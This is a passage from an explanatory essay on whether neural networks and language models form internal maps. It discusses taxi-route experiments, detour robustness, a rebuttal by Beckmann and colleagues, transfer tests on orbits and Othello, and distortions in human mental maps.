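The shortest-path model shows that good probe results and good behaviour can both coexist with an inconsistent map.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's rides. Their algorithm started with the real intersections and added a false street only when a ride could not be explained by real ones. Even for the random-walk model, the resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over others. Correct rides with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional errors in otherwise correct directions would not explain the result.

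They then forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. The table gives the share of rides that were still valid:

| Training rides | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Rides in the shortest-path training data average about 40 turns. If 1 percent of turns are detours, a 40-turn ride has a 67 percent chance of having none (0.99⁴⁰). The shortest-path model completed 69 percent of its rides, so it apparently failed on nearly every ride with a detour. The random-walk model, whose training data covered far more ways of getting around the city, handled detours much better.

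In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Pierre Beckmann, Matthieu Queloz and André Freitas dispute the verdict on the random-walk model. They found that the network represents nearly all the intersections accurately and uses these representations to choose turns. They attribute the illegal turns to errors in tracking the current position on the map. Training rides typically started 9 moves from the destination, while the rides used to draw the map started 32 moves away. When a long ride was in its late stages but still far from the destination, the activations represented the current intersection more weakly, and the network sometimes chose turns as if the ride were at a different intersection.

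They also found a problem with the compression test. In all 146 pairs of rides they examined, the activations identified the correct shared intersection, but 94 pairs failed the test. When they strengthened the representation of the correct intersection during rides, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success in a severe detour test rose from 63 to 72 percent. The gains support their explanation, though many failures remained.

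This reply doesn't work for the models trained on shortest routes, where Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 to 17 percent of intersections. They conclude that the training data mattered most. Ordinary writing about places probably resembles the shortest routes more than the random walks, because it repeatedly mentions the same well-known places and connections.

### Carrying the structure over to a new task

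*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a later paper by Vafa and other colleagues, retrained Othello networks on new tasks and ran the same kind of test on other networks. A network that has a map should quickly learn new tasks that depend on location, and in each task it should treat two routes to the same place alike.

In the main experiment, a transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences predicted planetary orbits with an R² above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The search found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. For a comparison model that received the masses and positions directly, it found Newton's law every time.

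Another test used the simplest possible map, a line of two to five positions along which an agent moves left or right. All the networks generalised less well as the line got longer. With five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 out of 1 for treating different routes to the same position alike, while other kinds of network scored between 0.57 and 0.78.

The networks tended to group situations by which moves were legal next. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct Othello boards, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Similarly, if text about two small Norwegian towns usually continues in the same way, learning exactly where each one is might barely improve a model's predictions, which would help explain the poor ordering of places within countries.

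Such grouping doesn't rule out a map, however. In the random-walk taxi model, intersections with the same legal turns had similar activations, but the network could still distinguish them. Poor results on a new task are also ambiguous, because further training may not use a map that the network already has, as in Park's experiment with Atlantis.

### How accurate a map has to be

People's mental maps are distorted too. In a 1978 experiment by Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe, most participants in San Diego thought that Reno was to the north-east. It is to the north-west, although Nevada is mostly east of California. Fulman and colleagues asked about this pair and used examples from the psychologist Barbara Tversky, who found that people imagine Europe and the United States as closer in latitude than they are. All three models wrongly placed Philadelphia north of Rome on every attempt.

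Psychologists take these errors as evidence that people organise their mental maps by state and country. Fulman and colleagues attribute the same errors in language models to associations learned from text, and state that the models have no mental maps. Both interpretations may be right, but the errors alone don't justify treating the two cases differently. Gurnee and Tegmark's proposed mesh of regions within regions would also produce these errors, so a wrong answer about Reno is stronger evidence that a model lacks accurate coordinates than that it has no map at all.

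Researchers therefore need to decide what would count as a map before they see the results. One standard is a perfect score on the taxi tests, but human drivers might not meet it. A more modest standard would be that a model's answers are consistent with each other. A map can be consistent but distorted, as a person's mental map often is. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) offers a way to check consistency. It asked a model for the distance between every pair of cities, used the answers to lay the cities out on a plane, and compared the layout with the real map, using counts of how often two cities appear together as a baseline.

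Any such standard should also state how precise the model must be. A model need not place neighbouring towns correctly if the claim is only that it has learned the layout of the continents. If the standard is human performance, people should answer the same questions under the same conditions. No published study appears to have tested language models, static vectors and people on the same set of contrast questions.
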